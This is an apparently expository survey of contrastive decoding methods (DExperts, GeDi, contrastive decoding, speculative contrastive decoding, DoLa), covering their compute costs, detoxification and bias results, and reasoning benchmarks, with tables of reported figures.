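### The cost of a second forward pass

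A forward pass runs the text through the network once and produces one set of logits. The formula needs two passes for every new token. Each pass takes roughly two floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) per parameter for each token, so the extra computation depends mainly on the size of the baseline.

O'Brien and Lewis paired an expert of 65.2 billion parameters with a baseline of 1.5 billion, which added 2.3% to the computation per token. The generated answers were also slightly longer, so total computation rose by 3.25%. At two bytes per parameter, the expert takes up about 130 gigabytes of memory and the baseline about 3. A fine-tuned model and its predecessor are the same size, so using both doubles the computation and the memory for parameters. Running one model with two prompts requires only one copy of the parameters, but each new token still takes two passes.

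Running time can increase by much more than the number of operations. Liu and colleagues timed DExperts with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, writing up to 20 tokens at a time:

| Version | Seconds | Relative to the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.094 | 1.0 |
| With two helpers of 124 million parameters each | 0.186 | 2.0 |
| Anti-only, with one helper of 774 million | 0.248 | 2.6 |
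| With two helpers of 774 million each | 0.334 | 3.6 |

The two small helpers add only about a third to the computation but double the time, probably because even a small network has to run its layers one after another and each pass has some fixed overhead. O'Brien and Lewis's 3.25% is the increase in operations, so the increase in time could be larger.

Context-aware decoding shows the same gap between operations and time. In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Xu (2023) counts the tokens each method processes. With a document of c tokens, a question of x tokens and an answer so far of y tokens, ordinary decoding processes c + x + y tokens. Context-aware decoding processes c + 2x + 2y, because the baseline processes the question and answer again without the document. For a 1,000-token document, a 20-token question and a 100-token answer, the total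 rises from 1,120 tokens to 1,240, or about 11%.

However, when Xu timed the two methods on news articles with a single graphics card, the time per token rose from 0.042 to 0.077 seconds, an increase of 83%. A model can read a whole document in parallel, but it has to write the answer one token at a time, and each of those tokens needs two passes. A program can instead run both prompts in one batch, but this uses more graphics memory.

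### Using the baseline to write drafts

A small baseline can also save time. In speculative decoding, an established way to speed up large models, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Speculative Contrastive Decoding*, let the baseline do the drafting, since the formula needs its predictions anyway. Each round has these steps:

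1. The baseline drafts four tokens, one at a time.
2. The expert processes all four in one pass, which gives its predictions at each position.
3. The program calculates the combined distribution at each position. It accepts a drafted token with a probability equal to its combined probability divided by its baseline probability, or always if that is more than 1.
4. At the first rejection, the program discards the rest of the draft. It draws a replacement from the tokens whose combined probability is higher than their baseline probability, in proportion to the excess.
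5. If it accepts all four, it draws a fifth from the combined distribution, which takes one more baseline pass.

The finished text has the same distribution as if both models had run at every token. Let γ be the number of drafted tokens, λ the chance of accepting each one, and c now the time for a baseline pass divided by the time for an expert pass. Compared with running the expert alone, the expected speed-up is:

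(1 − λ^(γ+1)) ÷ [(1 − λ) × (1 + cγ + cλ^γ)]

The first part, (1 − λ^(γ+1)) ÷ (1 − λ), is the average number of tokens per round. The last bracket is the time per round, measured in expert passes.

For Llama 2 models with 70 billion and 7 billion parameters, Yuan and colleagues calculate a speed-up of about 3.3 on school mathematics problems, assuming c = 0.05. An acceptance rate of 0.9 would produce that figure, while a rate of 0.5 would give 1.6. That value of c looks optimistic for a baseline a tenth the size of the expert, given how long the small helpers took in DExperts. With c = 0.2 and an acceptance rate of 0.9, the speed-up falls to 2.1. Yuan and colleagues warn that switching between the models could even make generation slower on poorly optimised systems. A higher β can also reduce the benefit, because it moves the combined distribution further from that of the model that writes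 the drafts.

If the baseline is as slow as the expert (c = 1) and the acceptance rate is 0.9, drafting runs at 0.72 times the speed of the expert alone, but 1.45 times the speed of running both models at every token.

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) timed their version of contrastive decoding in *Speculative Ensemble* and found it 1.11 to 2.23 times as fast as running both models at every token. When the expert accepts a whole draft, its pass also predicts the next token. That prediction starts a new draft for the baseline to check, so the two models take turns. Fu and colleagues prove that the method is never slower than the standard one for a weighted average of the two models' probabilities, because the acceptance rate is then at least the drafting model's weight. The proof doesn't cover contrastive decoding, which may reject most of what the baseline proposes.

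### Different vocabularies and restricted interfaces

The formula requires the two models to share a vocabulary. Two versions of one model nearly always do, as do many models of different sizes from one developer. Models from different developers often split text differently. For example, one may treat " world" as a single token where another uses two.

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes two simple ways to average the predictions of models with different vocabularies: use only the tokens the models share, or merge the vocabularies and assign zero probability to any token a model lacks. Merging works for an average but not for this formula, because a baseline probability of zero makes the ratio of the two models' probabilities infinite.

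Feeding one model the other's tokens can also produce misleading ratios. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave the small open model OLMo 2 the text "Hello wor". The model gave "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, although it gave " world" 0.03 after "Hello" alone. During training it had always seen " world" as one token, never split into " wor" and "ld". If OLMo 2 were the baseline, this low probability would look like a real difference from the expert.

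A more reliable solution is to compare the models' predictions for the next byte. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) both use bytes to combine models with different tokens. Hayase and colleagues' program finds every valid way to split the text so far into tokens, including splits whose last token may run past the end of the text. It then adds up the probabilities of all the splits that lead to the same next byte. This works with the tokenizers of most open-weight models and allows logit arithmetic between models from different developers. Generating text this way is slower because most tokens contain several bytes, and the program has to repeat the calculation for each byte.

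Some interfaces return only the most likely tokens. Liu and colleagues, for example, had access to only the top 100 for GPT-3 Ada. Sampling from that list has the same effect as top-k truncation with k = 100. If a plausibility mask is used, the list often includes every token that passes it. With α = 0.1, this is guaranteed when the expert's top token has a probability of at least 0.1, because no more than 91 tokens can then reach a tenth of the top probability.

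A restricted list from the baseline causes more trouble, because it omits the tokens the baseline gives the lowest probabilities, and these often have the highest log-ratios. The lowest probability listed is only an upper bound on the baseline probability of each missing token. If the program uses that value for all of them, it will underestimate their log-ratios and amplify them too little.

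## A model trained on unwanted text as the baseline: controlling toxicity and sentiment

Language models learn from web text, some of which is abusive, so they sometimes produce insults or slurs after a harmless prompt. DExperts, Liu and colleagues' method, reduces this by training one model to write abusive comments and then subtracting that model's predictions. The 2021 results are for GPT-2 and a small GPT-3 model, both long out of date, but researchers still compare new methods against DExperts, and some of those methods use the same kind of contrast between models.

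### Building the two helpers

The training data come from a public competition on classifying online comments, each labelled by several people. Liu and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its annotators marked it as toxic, counted it as non-toxic if none did, and discarded the rest. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic comments and another on about 1.4 million non-toxic ones. With the smallest GPT-2, fine-tuning on a single graphics card took 18 minutes for the toxic comments and under three hours for the non-toxic ones.

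During generation, the program adds α times the difference between the helpers' logits (non-toxic minus toxic) to those of the base model, GPT-2 Large.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed". The toxic helper gives *her* a higher probability than *his* as the next word, so the method lowers the score of *her*. A list of banned words would miss this, because *her* is harmless in itself but makes a violent ending more likely.

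### Why the non-toxic helper matters

The non-toxic helper still has some prejudice, and Liu and colleagues consider a completely unbiased language model impossible. They include this helper because it has learned from the same kind of text as the toxic one. Fine-tuning on toxic comments makes a model abusive and also makes it write in the style of a comment section. The non-toxic helper learns the style without the abuse, so most of the style cancels in the subtraction and the difference mainly reflects toxicity.

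The two-model "anti-only" version replaces the non-toxic helper with the base model. The comment style no longer cancels out, so the formula pushes the text away from ordinary informal language as well as abuse.

To test this, Liu and colleagues took 10,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text, and generated 25 continuations of each, up to 20 tokens long. Perspective, a commercial tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1. The table shows the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more. Perplexity is computed with the larger GPT-2 XL, and diversity is a count of distinct three-word sequences, adjusted for length. All versions of DExperts use α = 2.

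| Method | Probability of a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 25.5 | 0.85 |
| Non-toxic helper writing alone | 0.464 | 40.6 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 trained further on non-toxic web text | 0.360 | 31.2 | 0.84 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 | 0.83 |
| DExperts, anti-only | 0.191 | 52.0 | 0.73 |
| DExperts, large helpers | 0.128 | 32.4 | 0.84 |
| DExperts, small helpers | 0.118 | 38.2 | 0.83 |

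The non-toxic helper is only slightly less toxic than GPT-2 when used alone, so the improvement comes mostly from contrasting it with the toxic model. The anti-only version, which omits the helper, has twice GPT-2's perplexity and the lowest diversity in the table.

These probabilities make toxic text look more common than it is, because a prompt counts if any of its 25 continuations is toxic. If all the prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, 0.520 would correspond to about 2.9% of continuations being toxic, and 0.128 to about 0.5%.

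Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations. Raters chose DExperts over GPT-2 as less toxic 10% more often than the reverse, and judged the two equally fluent. This advantage is smaller than the one in the table, probably because the raters saw randomly chosen continuations, while the table uses the worst of 25.

The helpers need little data. Liu and colleagues trained a pair on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments, in about three minutes. This pair reduced toxicity to roughly GeDi's level, although larger training sets worked better. The helpers also don't have to come from the model they steer. The GPT-2 helpers reduced GPT-3 Ada's probability of producing a toxic continuation from 0.515 to 0.111.

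### Steering sentiment

For sentiment, Liu and colleagues trained one helper on positive film reviews and the other on negative ones, with fewer than 5,000 reviews each. They tested the pair on prompts made from sentence openings in general web text. GPT-2 produced positive and negative continuations about equally often for "neutral" prompts, and only negative ones for "negative" prompts. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labelled positive.

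| Method | Neutral prompts | Negative prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 |
| Anti-only, subtracting the negative helper | 60.7 | 4.4 | 46.0 |
| Positive helper writing alone | 79.8 | 43.8 | 64.3 |
| DExperts, both helpers, α = 3.2 | 94.5 | 36.4 | 45.8 |

The anti-only version does much worse here than it did with toxicity, because removing toxicity was the whole goal there, while removing negativity may leave the text merely neutral. The positive helper does best on negative prompts, but it tends to write film reviews whatever the subject, which raises its perplexity.

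The classifier was trained on the same collection of reviews as the helper models, which may favour DExperts. Human raters also preferred DExperts, though. When the task was to continue a positive prompt negatively, they chose it over GPT-2 and three other methods in 62 to 78% of comparisons.

In a preliminary system for rewriting sentences, setting α to −3.5 turned "Oatmilk is tasty and good for the environment" into a claim that oatmilk is toxic and bad for the environment. A negative α would make the version that controls toxicity produce more abuse, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people could use the technique to generate hateful text.

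### GeDi: a similar correction through Bayes' rule

Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, had already used contrasting predictions to detoxify GPT-2. They train a single helper on both kinds of text, with a label at the start of each example that marks it as toxic or non-toxic. During generation, the program runs the helper once with each label and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability that the text would count as non-toxic if a given token came next:

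combined probability ∝ base model's probability × (probability of the desired label)^ω

Let r be how many times more likely the text, including the new token, is under the desired label than under the undesired one. If the two labels are equally common, the probability of the desired label is r ÷ (1 + r). DExperts instead multiplies by a ratio directly.

The two corrections are similar for bad tokens but not for good ones. At ω = 1, GeDi's factor is about 0.01 if r is 0.01, 0.91 if r is 10, and 0.99 if r is 100. GeDi therefore barely distinguishes between the last two tokens, whereas multiplying by r directly would boost the last one ten times as much as the other. As a result, GeDi mostly suppresses unwanted tokens, while DExperts also promotes the tokens most typical of the desired text. GeDi's r also covers all the text so far, not only the next token as in DExperts. In practice, Krause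 and colleagues also adjust r for the length of the text and remove tokens with a low probability of the desired label.

The sentiment experiment is good evidence that contrasting the helpers' predictions cancels the domain they share. The helpers were trained on film reviews and then used to generate positive continuations of book chapters. When they wrote the text themselves, raters thought 55 to 61% of it resembled a film review. When they only guided GPT-2 XL, that fell to 2% for positive text, but up to 16% of negative text still resembled a review.

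Human raters also found GeDi's text less toxic than GPT-2 XL's. On a scale from 1 (non-toxic) to 3 (toxic), the average fell from 1.45 to 1.17 or 1.13, depending on how the helper was trained, with no loss of linguistic quality. DExperts did better than GeDi in Liu and colleagues' toxicity test, but the formula may not be the only reason. Liu and colleagues used GeDi's published helper, which was trained on a different set of comments. For sentiment, they retrained GeDi on their own data, and it did slightly worse than before.

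### How far to trust the scores

A Perspective score estimates the probability that text is toxic, so a score of 0.7 indicates more certainty than a score of 0.5, not worse abuse. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, Saglam and Kalogerias (2026) cite an 88% rate of agreement between the 0.5 threshold and human raters. Perspective also changes over time, so scores from 2021 and 2026 aren't directly comparable. For this reason, they rescored all the methods in their comparison.

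In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) checked Perspective's toxicity scores against human annotators' ratings. They detoxified a model with 1.4 billion parameters by filtering its training data, discarding toxic outputs and adjusting its internal activity, but didn't test DExperts or GeDi. After strong detoxification, annotators disagreed with most of the scores above 0.75. False alarms make up a larger share of high scores as real toxicity becomes rarer. For the model with the most strictly filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

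However, the human ratings in that study improved, and they mostly ranked the methods in the same order as Perspective. A fall from 0.520 to 0.128 is therefore probably a real improvement, especially since Liu and colleagues' raters also preferred DExperts. The gap between 0.128 and 0.118 is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

### Harmless text that detoxification suppresses

Detoxification can also make a model worse at handling harmless text by or about minorities. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) measured this with non-toxic tweets in African-American English and equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American English tweets. The ratio rose to almost 400 as GeDi's strength increased. Another method, which steers the model's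 internal activity with a toxicity classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Human raters preferred GeDi for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African-American English as when it was in White-aligned English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often mistake it for abuse. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear in many toxic comments because abusive people target those groups. A helper trained on such comments learns to associate the dialect and the identity words with toxicity.

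Xu and colleagues didn't test DExperts, but its helpers were trained on the same competition data. The non-toxic helper can cancel only features that are equally common in both sets of comments, and these words are more common in the toxic set. DExperts would therefore probably suppress them too, and more strongly as α increases.

Welbl and colleagues found a similar loss after filtering training data. The filtered models became worse at predicting all kinds of text, especially text about women and ethnic minorities and tweets in African-American English. But when people rated the model's own output, average toxicity fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for prompts in African-American English, and from 0.10 to 0.04 for White-aligned prompts. People who write in the dialect may therefore get less abuse from a detoxified model, but also less relevant answers.

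Since the problem comes from the labels, better labels should reduce it. Xu and colleagues recommend changing how data is annotated, but warn that this can be expensive and that methods for correcting biased data remain imperfect. The small training sets that DExperts can use might help, because people who know the dialect could check 650 comments by hand. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether checking the labels this way removes the bias.

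### Detoxification studies since 2024

Recent results for DExperts are mixed. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the toxicity test on GPT-2 Small with α = 1.5. DExperts reduced the share of toxic continuations of non-toxic prompts from about 4.2% to zero, but the test was easier than the original because they generated one continuation per prompt instead of 25. On ToxiGen, a collection of hateful statements that avoid slurs, 98.5% of continuations scored as safe. The true figure may be lower, since automatic classifiers are worse at recognising implicit hate. Each continuation took about ten times as long with DExperts. Running three models of equal size should take closer to three times as long, so their implementation probably accounts for much of the delay.

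In *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, Das and Srihari (2024) applied DExperts to a small conversational model. The share of replies rated "needs intervention", the most serious category, fell from 6.5% to 2.6%. The share rated "possibly needs caution" rose from 11.3% to 14.2%, so some of the improvement was a shift from serious problems to milder ones.

Two other studies tested DExperts on models with up to 7 billion parameters, alongside newer methods that use the contrast to prepare training data. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) generates text by subtracting a toxic GPT-2 XL's predictions from those of the ordinary model, with a plausibility mask, and then fine-tunes other models on that text. HSPD, the method in *Detoxification for LLM* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a model rewrite toxic text while a small toxic model identifies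 tokens to suppress. Both methods use the contrast only once, to produce the text, which can then train a model with any vocabulary.

The table shows Shao and colleagues' results for the probability that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, with perplexity in brackets. They used ToxiGen prompts and a different toxicity classifier, so their results aren't comparable with those from 2021.

| Model | Unmodified | DExperts | UniDetox | HSPD |
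|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 (17.5) | 0.48 (18.1) | 0.42 (11.3) | 0.18 (21.5) |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 (7.5) | 0.45 (10.6) | 0.28 (7.0) | 0.16 (18.4) |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 (16.7) | 0.60 (26.7) | 0.26 (10.9) | 0.16 (22.9) |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 (10.7) | 0.29 (28.2) | 0.31 (10.7) | 0.13 (25.0) |

DExperts reduces toxicity in every model tested, but by very different amounts, and it nearly triples perplexity on Falcon-7B. Lu and colleagues found that the best strength also varies by model. At β = 1.8, perplexity rose to 69 on GPT-2 XL but only to 26 on OPT-6.7B. Their comparison with UniDetox puts DExperts at a disadvantage, because they tested only the anti-only version and capped its strength to keep perplexity close to UniDetox's. At its more effective setting, UniDetox lowered LLaMA2-7B's score on a general knowledge test from 41.7% to 36.3%, compared with 39.7% for DExperts, and made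 the model's text less varied.

These models are also old. Using DExperts with a newer model family usually requires training new helpers, because the helpers must have the same vocabulary as the model they steer.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the contrast accounts for much of HSPD's effect. GPT-2 XL's probability of a toxic continuation was 0.48 after training on text rewritten with instructions alone, and 0.26 when the rewriting also used the contrast. Their version of the contrast didn't always do better than the (1+β) formula, although they present it as an improvement. For LLaMA2-7B, the (1+β) formula gave a probability of 0.15, while their versions gave between 0.16 and 0.20. For Falcon-7B, the (1+β) formula gave 0.20, slightly worse than the 0.18 from instructions alone.

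The contrast's effect also depends on the size of the rewriting model. Contrasting with a toxic model of 0.5 billion parameters clearly helped a 3-billion-parameter rewriter but had almost no effect on a 7-billion-parameter one. The larger rewriter may already follow the instruction to remove toxicity well enough to leave little to correct.

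## A smaller or less trained model as the baseline: text quality and reasoning

Contrastive decoding needs no extra training, unlike DExperts, which needs a model trained to produce the unwanted text. The baseline is an unmodified small model from the same family as the expert. Li and colleagues designed the method in 2022 to remove the general faults of weak models, and O'Brien and Lewis applied it to reasoning a year later. The experts in these two studies were GPT-2, OPT and the first LLaMA models, all now obsolete. Tests on newer models show less consistent improvements, and some show none.

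### Faults that shrink as models grow

Language models of every size repeat themselves and drift off topic, but small models do so more. Li and colleagues found that under greedy decoding, 71% of four-token sequences from GPT-2 XL were repeats, compared with 40% from the much larger GPT-3 Davinci.

Even when a large and a small model both give a repetitive word high probability, the large model often gives it less, which leaves some probability for better words. In the "1961" example, the large model puts much of its probability on "Hawaii" and "Honolulu", which are already in the text. The small model gives "1961" a far lower probability than the large model does, so subtracting the small model's log-probabilities puts "1961" ahead.

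Li and colleagues tested this idea on three kinds of Wikipedia-style text. The table shows averages per token.

| Text | Expert's log-probability | Expert's log-probability minus the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | −0.79 | 0.21 |
| Sampled from a model | −2.93 | 0.59 |
| Written by people | −3.20 | 0.62 |

A search for the most probable text would choose repetitive text, but a search for the largest difference between the two models would rank it last. The other two kinds of text have almost the same difference, although sampled text tends to drift. The figures therefore support the hypothesis better for repetition than for drift.

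### Contrastive decoding for open-ended writing

The main experiments paired OPT-13B with OPT-125M (13 billion and 125 million parameters) and GPT-2 XL with GPT-2 Small. Each pair generated 256-token continuations from the first 32 words of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories. Beam search searched for the continuation with the largest total difference in log-probability, subject to the plausibility mask. The baseline received only the last token of the prompt so that it would drift off topic more easily, but giving it the whole prompt made little difference to human ratings.

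Crowdworkers compared the continuations in pairs. On average, they judged contrastive decoding more coherent 2.6 times as often as nucleus sampling, but more fluent only 1.4 times as often. On GPT-2 XL's stories, they judged nucleus sampling more fluent, by 49% to 40%.

The gain in coherence doesn't depend on beam search. On Wikipedia text, GPT-2 XL scored 0.69 for coherence with beam search, 0.68 when Li and colleagues sampled from the contrast scores instead, and 0.57 with nucleus sampling. Some of the gain may come from the mask.

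Nucleus sampling is also fairly easy to beat on coherence, because it picks tokens at random. Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, used contrastive search as a harder comparison. Despite its name, contrastive search uses only one model. It penalises repetition directly by taking the five or six most probable tokens and lowering the score of any whose internal representation closely resembles that of an earlier token.

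Four graders compared GPT-2 XL's continuations of 150 prompts and chose the one more likely to be by a person:

| Text | Preferred contrastive search | Preferred contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News | 68.5% | 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 65.0% | 33.0% |
| Stories | 67.0% | 32.0% |

Su had helped to devise contrastive search, but the graders came from an outside platform and saw the two texts in random order.

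The automatic scores conflict. Contrastive decoding scores higher on MAUVE, which measures resemblance to human writing (0.92 against 0.84 on news). On coherence, each paper's preferred method does better on that paper's own measure. Su and Xu's measure is the probability that another language model assigns to the continuation, and greedy decoding scores best on it despite its repetition. The human preferences are better evidence, and they suggest that contrastive decoding improved on random sampling, but that a second model wasn't the best way to stop GPT-2 XL from repeating itself.

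### How weak the baseline should be

Li and colleagues tried different pairings of GPT-2 models as expert and baseline. The largest model as expert and the smallest as baseline produced the best text. Quality fell when the baseline was larger than the expert, and using the same model for both produced highly repetitive text.

A baseline can also be too weak. Using a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, lowered MAUVE to 0.73, compared with more than 0.9 in the main experiments. The trigram model's mistakes differ too much from the expert's, so subtracting its predictions doesn't remove the expert's faults.

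The method also assumes that the expert's most probable outputs are poor. In summarisation, the most probable outputs of both small and large models are usually good. Subtracting a small summarisation model's predictions gave summaries that overlapped less with human-written summaries than ordinary beam search output did.

### School mathematics

Reasoning is a less obvious use because greedy decoding already works fairly well there. O'Brien and Lewis tested LLaMA models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, using the (1+β) formula with greedy decoding. The baseline was a LLaMA-style model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the prompt contained eight problems with worked solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

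| Expert | β = 0 | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7 | 11.5 | 13.6 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 17.0 | 21.0 | 22.9 | 20.4 |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0 | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.6 |

This is an old result, in which LLaMA-65B's best score narrowly beat the 57.1 reported for GPT-3.5. At β = 1, the model did worse than with no contrast. But the best strength depends on the task. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, LLaMA-65B's score rose from 84.2 to 87.4 at β = 0.5 and to 88.0 at β = 1.

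O'Brien and Lewis also varied the baseline, keeping LLaMA-65B as the expert and β at 0.5:

| Baseline | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-7B after 130 billion tokens of training | 57.0 |
| LLaMA-7B after 300 billion tokens | 56.8 |
| LLaMA-7B fully trained, after 1.3 trillion tokens | 49.9 |
| LLaMA-65B itself, prompted with wrong solutions | 52.0 |

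The three LLaMA-7B baselines are the same size, so parameter count can't explain why two of them help and one hurts. The fully trained model has probably learned too much of what the expert relies on, so subtracting its logits penalises good steps along with bad ones. An early checkpoint (a copy saved partway through training) has less of that knowledge. O'Brien and Lewis compare the formula to an extra step of training, because it exaggerates what a model learns late in training.

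The wrongly prompted LLaMA-65B is a poor baseline for a similar reason. Even with wrong solutions as examples, it solved 41.3% of the problems, compared with 13.5% when the prompt contained no written reasoning, so it had little weakness to subtract.

O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 problems by hand. With contrastive decoding, arithmetic errors rose from four to eight, while missing steps fell from 22 to 20 and misunderstandings from 24 to 21. These differences are too small to mean much on their own. LLaMA-65B's accuracy also fell from 58.4% to 57.6% in a separate test on bare sums, which supports the finding on arithmetic. In a much larger sample of solutions, contrastive decoding also reduced copying from the question, which doesn't advance a solution.

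### Where the method doesn't help

The improvement on GSM8K depends on written reasoning. When O'Brien and Lewis removed the reasoning from the examples in the prompt, contrastive decoding no longer gave a consistent gain. It also didn't help on MATH, a harder set of problems, where LLaMA-65B scored 10.6% without it and 10.3% with it. They suggest that contrastive decoding helps only when the expert is clearly better than the baseline at a task, and that these tasks were too hard for both models.

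Recall of facts got slightly worse. Scores fell from 72.2 to 69.9 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and from 60.0 to 57.8 on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. TriviaQA's answer key omits many correct answers, and about half of the answers marked wrong that O'Brien and Lewis checked by hand were correct. Correcting for this would raise the two TriviaQA scores to roughly 85.8 and 83.7, a similar loss.

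### Extrapolation towards a larger model

One possible reason for losing easy facts comes from Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*. Suppose a token's logit changes in a straight line as models get larger, with size measured on a logarithmic scale. The baseline and the expert give two points on the line, and the formula continues the line beyond the expert. Chang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the combined logits are those of a larger, hypothetical model. Written in terms of β, its size is:

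hypothetical size = expert size × (expert size ÷ baseline size)^β

For LLaMA-65B and the 1.5-billion-parameter baseline, this gives about 170 billion parameters at β = 0.25, 430 billion at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1.

The account explains why the two models should come from one family. If their training data differ, the formula extrapolates that difference too. A baseline that mentions Biden more often than the expert would push the output towards Trump, regardless of the facts. The account also fits the finding that a small baseline works better, because a line drawn through two distant points is usually more reliable than one drawn through two close points.

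However, the linear assumption predicts accuracy poorly on GSM8K. LLaMA-7B at β = 1 should behave like a model with about 33 billion parameters, but it solved only 11.0% of the problems, while the real LLaMA-30B solved 35.2%. Even at β = 0.5, where the hypothetical size is 15 billion, it solved 13.6%, compared with 17.0% for the real LLaMA-13B. The formula may move the logits in a useful direction, but it doesn't match the larger model's accuracy here. Chang and colleagues expect the linear assumption to fail on some tasks.

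They call one such failure "obvious blindness". In their example, the clues in a question about flying animals point to "bees". Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the expert also gives a fair probability to "invertebrates". Suppose the logits for "bees" are 5 under the baseline and 6 under the expert, and those for "invertebrates" are 0 and 4 (made-up numbers). The expert makes "bees" about seven times as likely as "invertebrates". At β = 1, however, the combined logits are 7 and 8. "Invertebrates" wins because its logit rises by 4 from baseline to expert, while that of "bees" rises by only 1. The usual mask doesn't prevent this, since "invertebrates" has more than a tenth of the top probability under the expert.

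Chang and colleagues' remedy, asymptotic probability decoding, replaces the straight line with a curve that levels off:

1. They run several models of one family on the same text and record the probabilities of the likely next tokens.
2. For each token, a small network fits an exponential curve to the way its probability changes with model size. The curve's limit is the estimate for an infinitely large model.
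3. They fine-tune the smallest model, together with the curve-fitting network, so that subtracting its logits from the expert's gives probabilities close to those limits.

Only the expert and the altered baseline run during generation, so the cost is the same as for contrastive decoding.

The clearest test uses science questions from the QASC dataset, with the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model as the expert. The table shows the perplexity of the correct answer, so lower is better.

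| Method | Question only | Question with relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B alone | 8.13 | 5.70 |
| Contrastive decoding | 7.74 | 5.69 |
| Asymptotic probability decoding | 7.77 | 5.02 |
| Pythia 12B alone | 7.61 | 4.78 |

Adding the facts makes the questions easier, and the new method beats contrastive decoding only when they are added, as expected if it fixes mistakes on obvious answers. The effect on accuracy is small. On CommonsenseQA, another set of questions, accuracy is 65.8% for the expert alone, 67.1% with contrastive decoding and 68.5% with the new method.

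When OPT-6.7B wrote longer continuations of Wikipedia sentences, the remedy was compared with contrastive decoding at the same sampling setting. It reduced the share of names that don't appear in the relevant articles from 36.0% to 32.3%, but increased the share of continuations with severe repetition from 2.5% to 5.2%. The method needs several small models trained in the same way, which many newer model families lack.

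### Earlier layers of the same network

A model can also serve as its own weaker baseline. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted to logits. Converting an earlier layer's output in the same way gives a rougher prediction. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) subtracts that prediction from the final one.

The capital of Washington state is one example. "Seattle" has a high probability in all the layers, probably because it fits the grammar of the sentence. The correct answer, "Olympia", gains probability only in the later layers, so subtracting an earlier layer's log-probabilities from the final layer's favours it. At each token, the method picks the earlier layer whose distribution differs most from the final layer's, takes the plain difference of log-probabilities and applies the mask. This needs no second model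 and adds little time.

On GSM8K, DoLa raised LLaMA-65B's score from 51.2 to 54.0 but lowered LLaMA-7B's from 10.8 to 10.5. Chuang and colleagues also tried LLaMA-7B as a conventional baseline for LLaMA-65B, which reduced the score to 44.0. DoLa's largest gains were on TruthfulQA, a test built around plausible but false answers, where it raised the share of probability LLaMA-7B gave to true answers from 41% to 64%.

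Much of that gain came from the scoring. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Steering off Course* that Chuang and colleagues summed the raw differences as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour an answer because of its length. With proper probabilities, LLaMA-7B's figure is 52%. Da Silva and colleagues then tested ten models, including LLaMA-7B. FACTOR, the other test in the table, measures how often a model prefers the correct continuation of a news text.

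| Model | TruthfulQA, plain | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, plain | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 41 | 52 | 58 | 63 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 37 | 52 | 51 | 48 |
| Llama 2 7B | 43 | 44 | 72 | 73 |
| OLMo 7B | 40 | 40 | 67 | 67 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 48 | 76 | 76 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49 | 49 | 76 | 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 58 | 51 | 69 | 68 |
| Llama 2 70B | 54 | 54 | 83 | 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 56 | 56 | 85 | 86 |
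| Qwen 2 72B | 63 | 46 | 82 | 82 |

Only LLaMA 7B, the one model here from the family used in the original paper, improves clearly on both tests. Da Silva and colleagues searched for good settings for every model, so the comparison doesn't put DoLa at a disadvantage. They explain the other models' results by saying that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers start to rise at the same layer, so an earlier layer holds little information about which answer is right.

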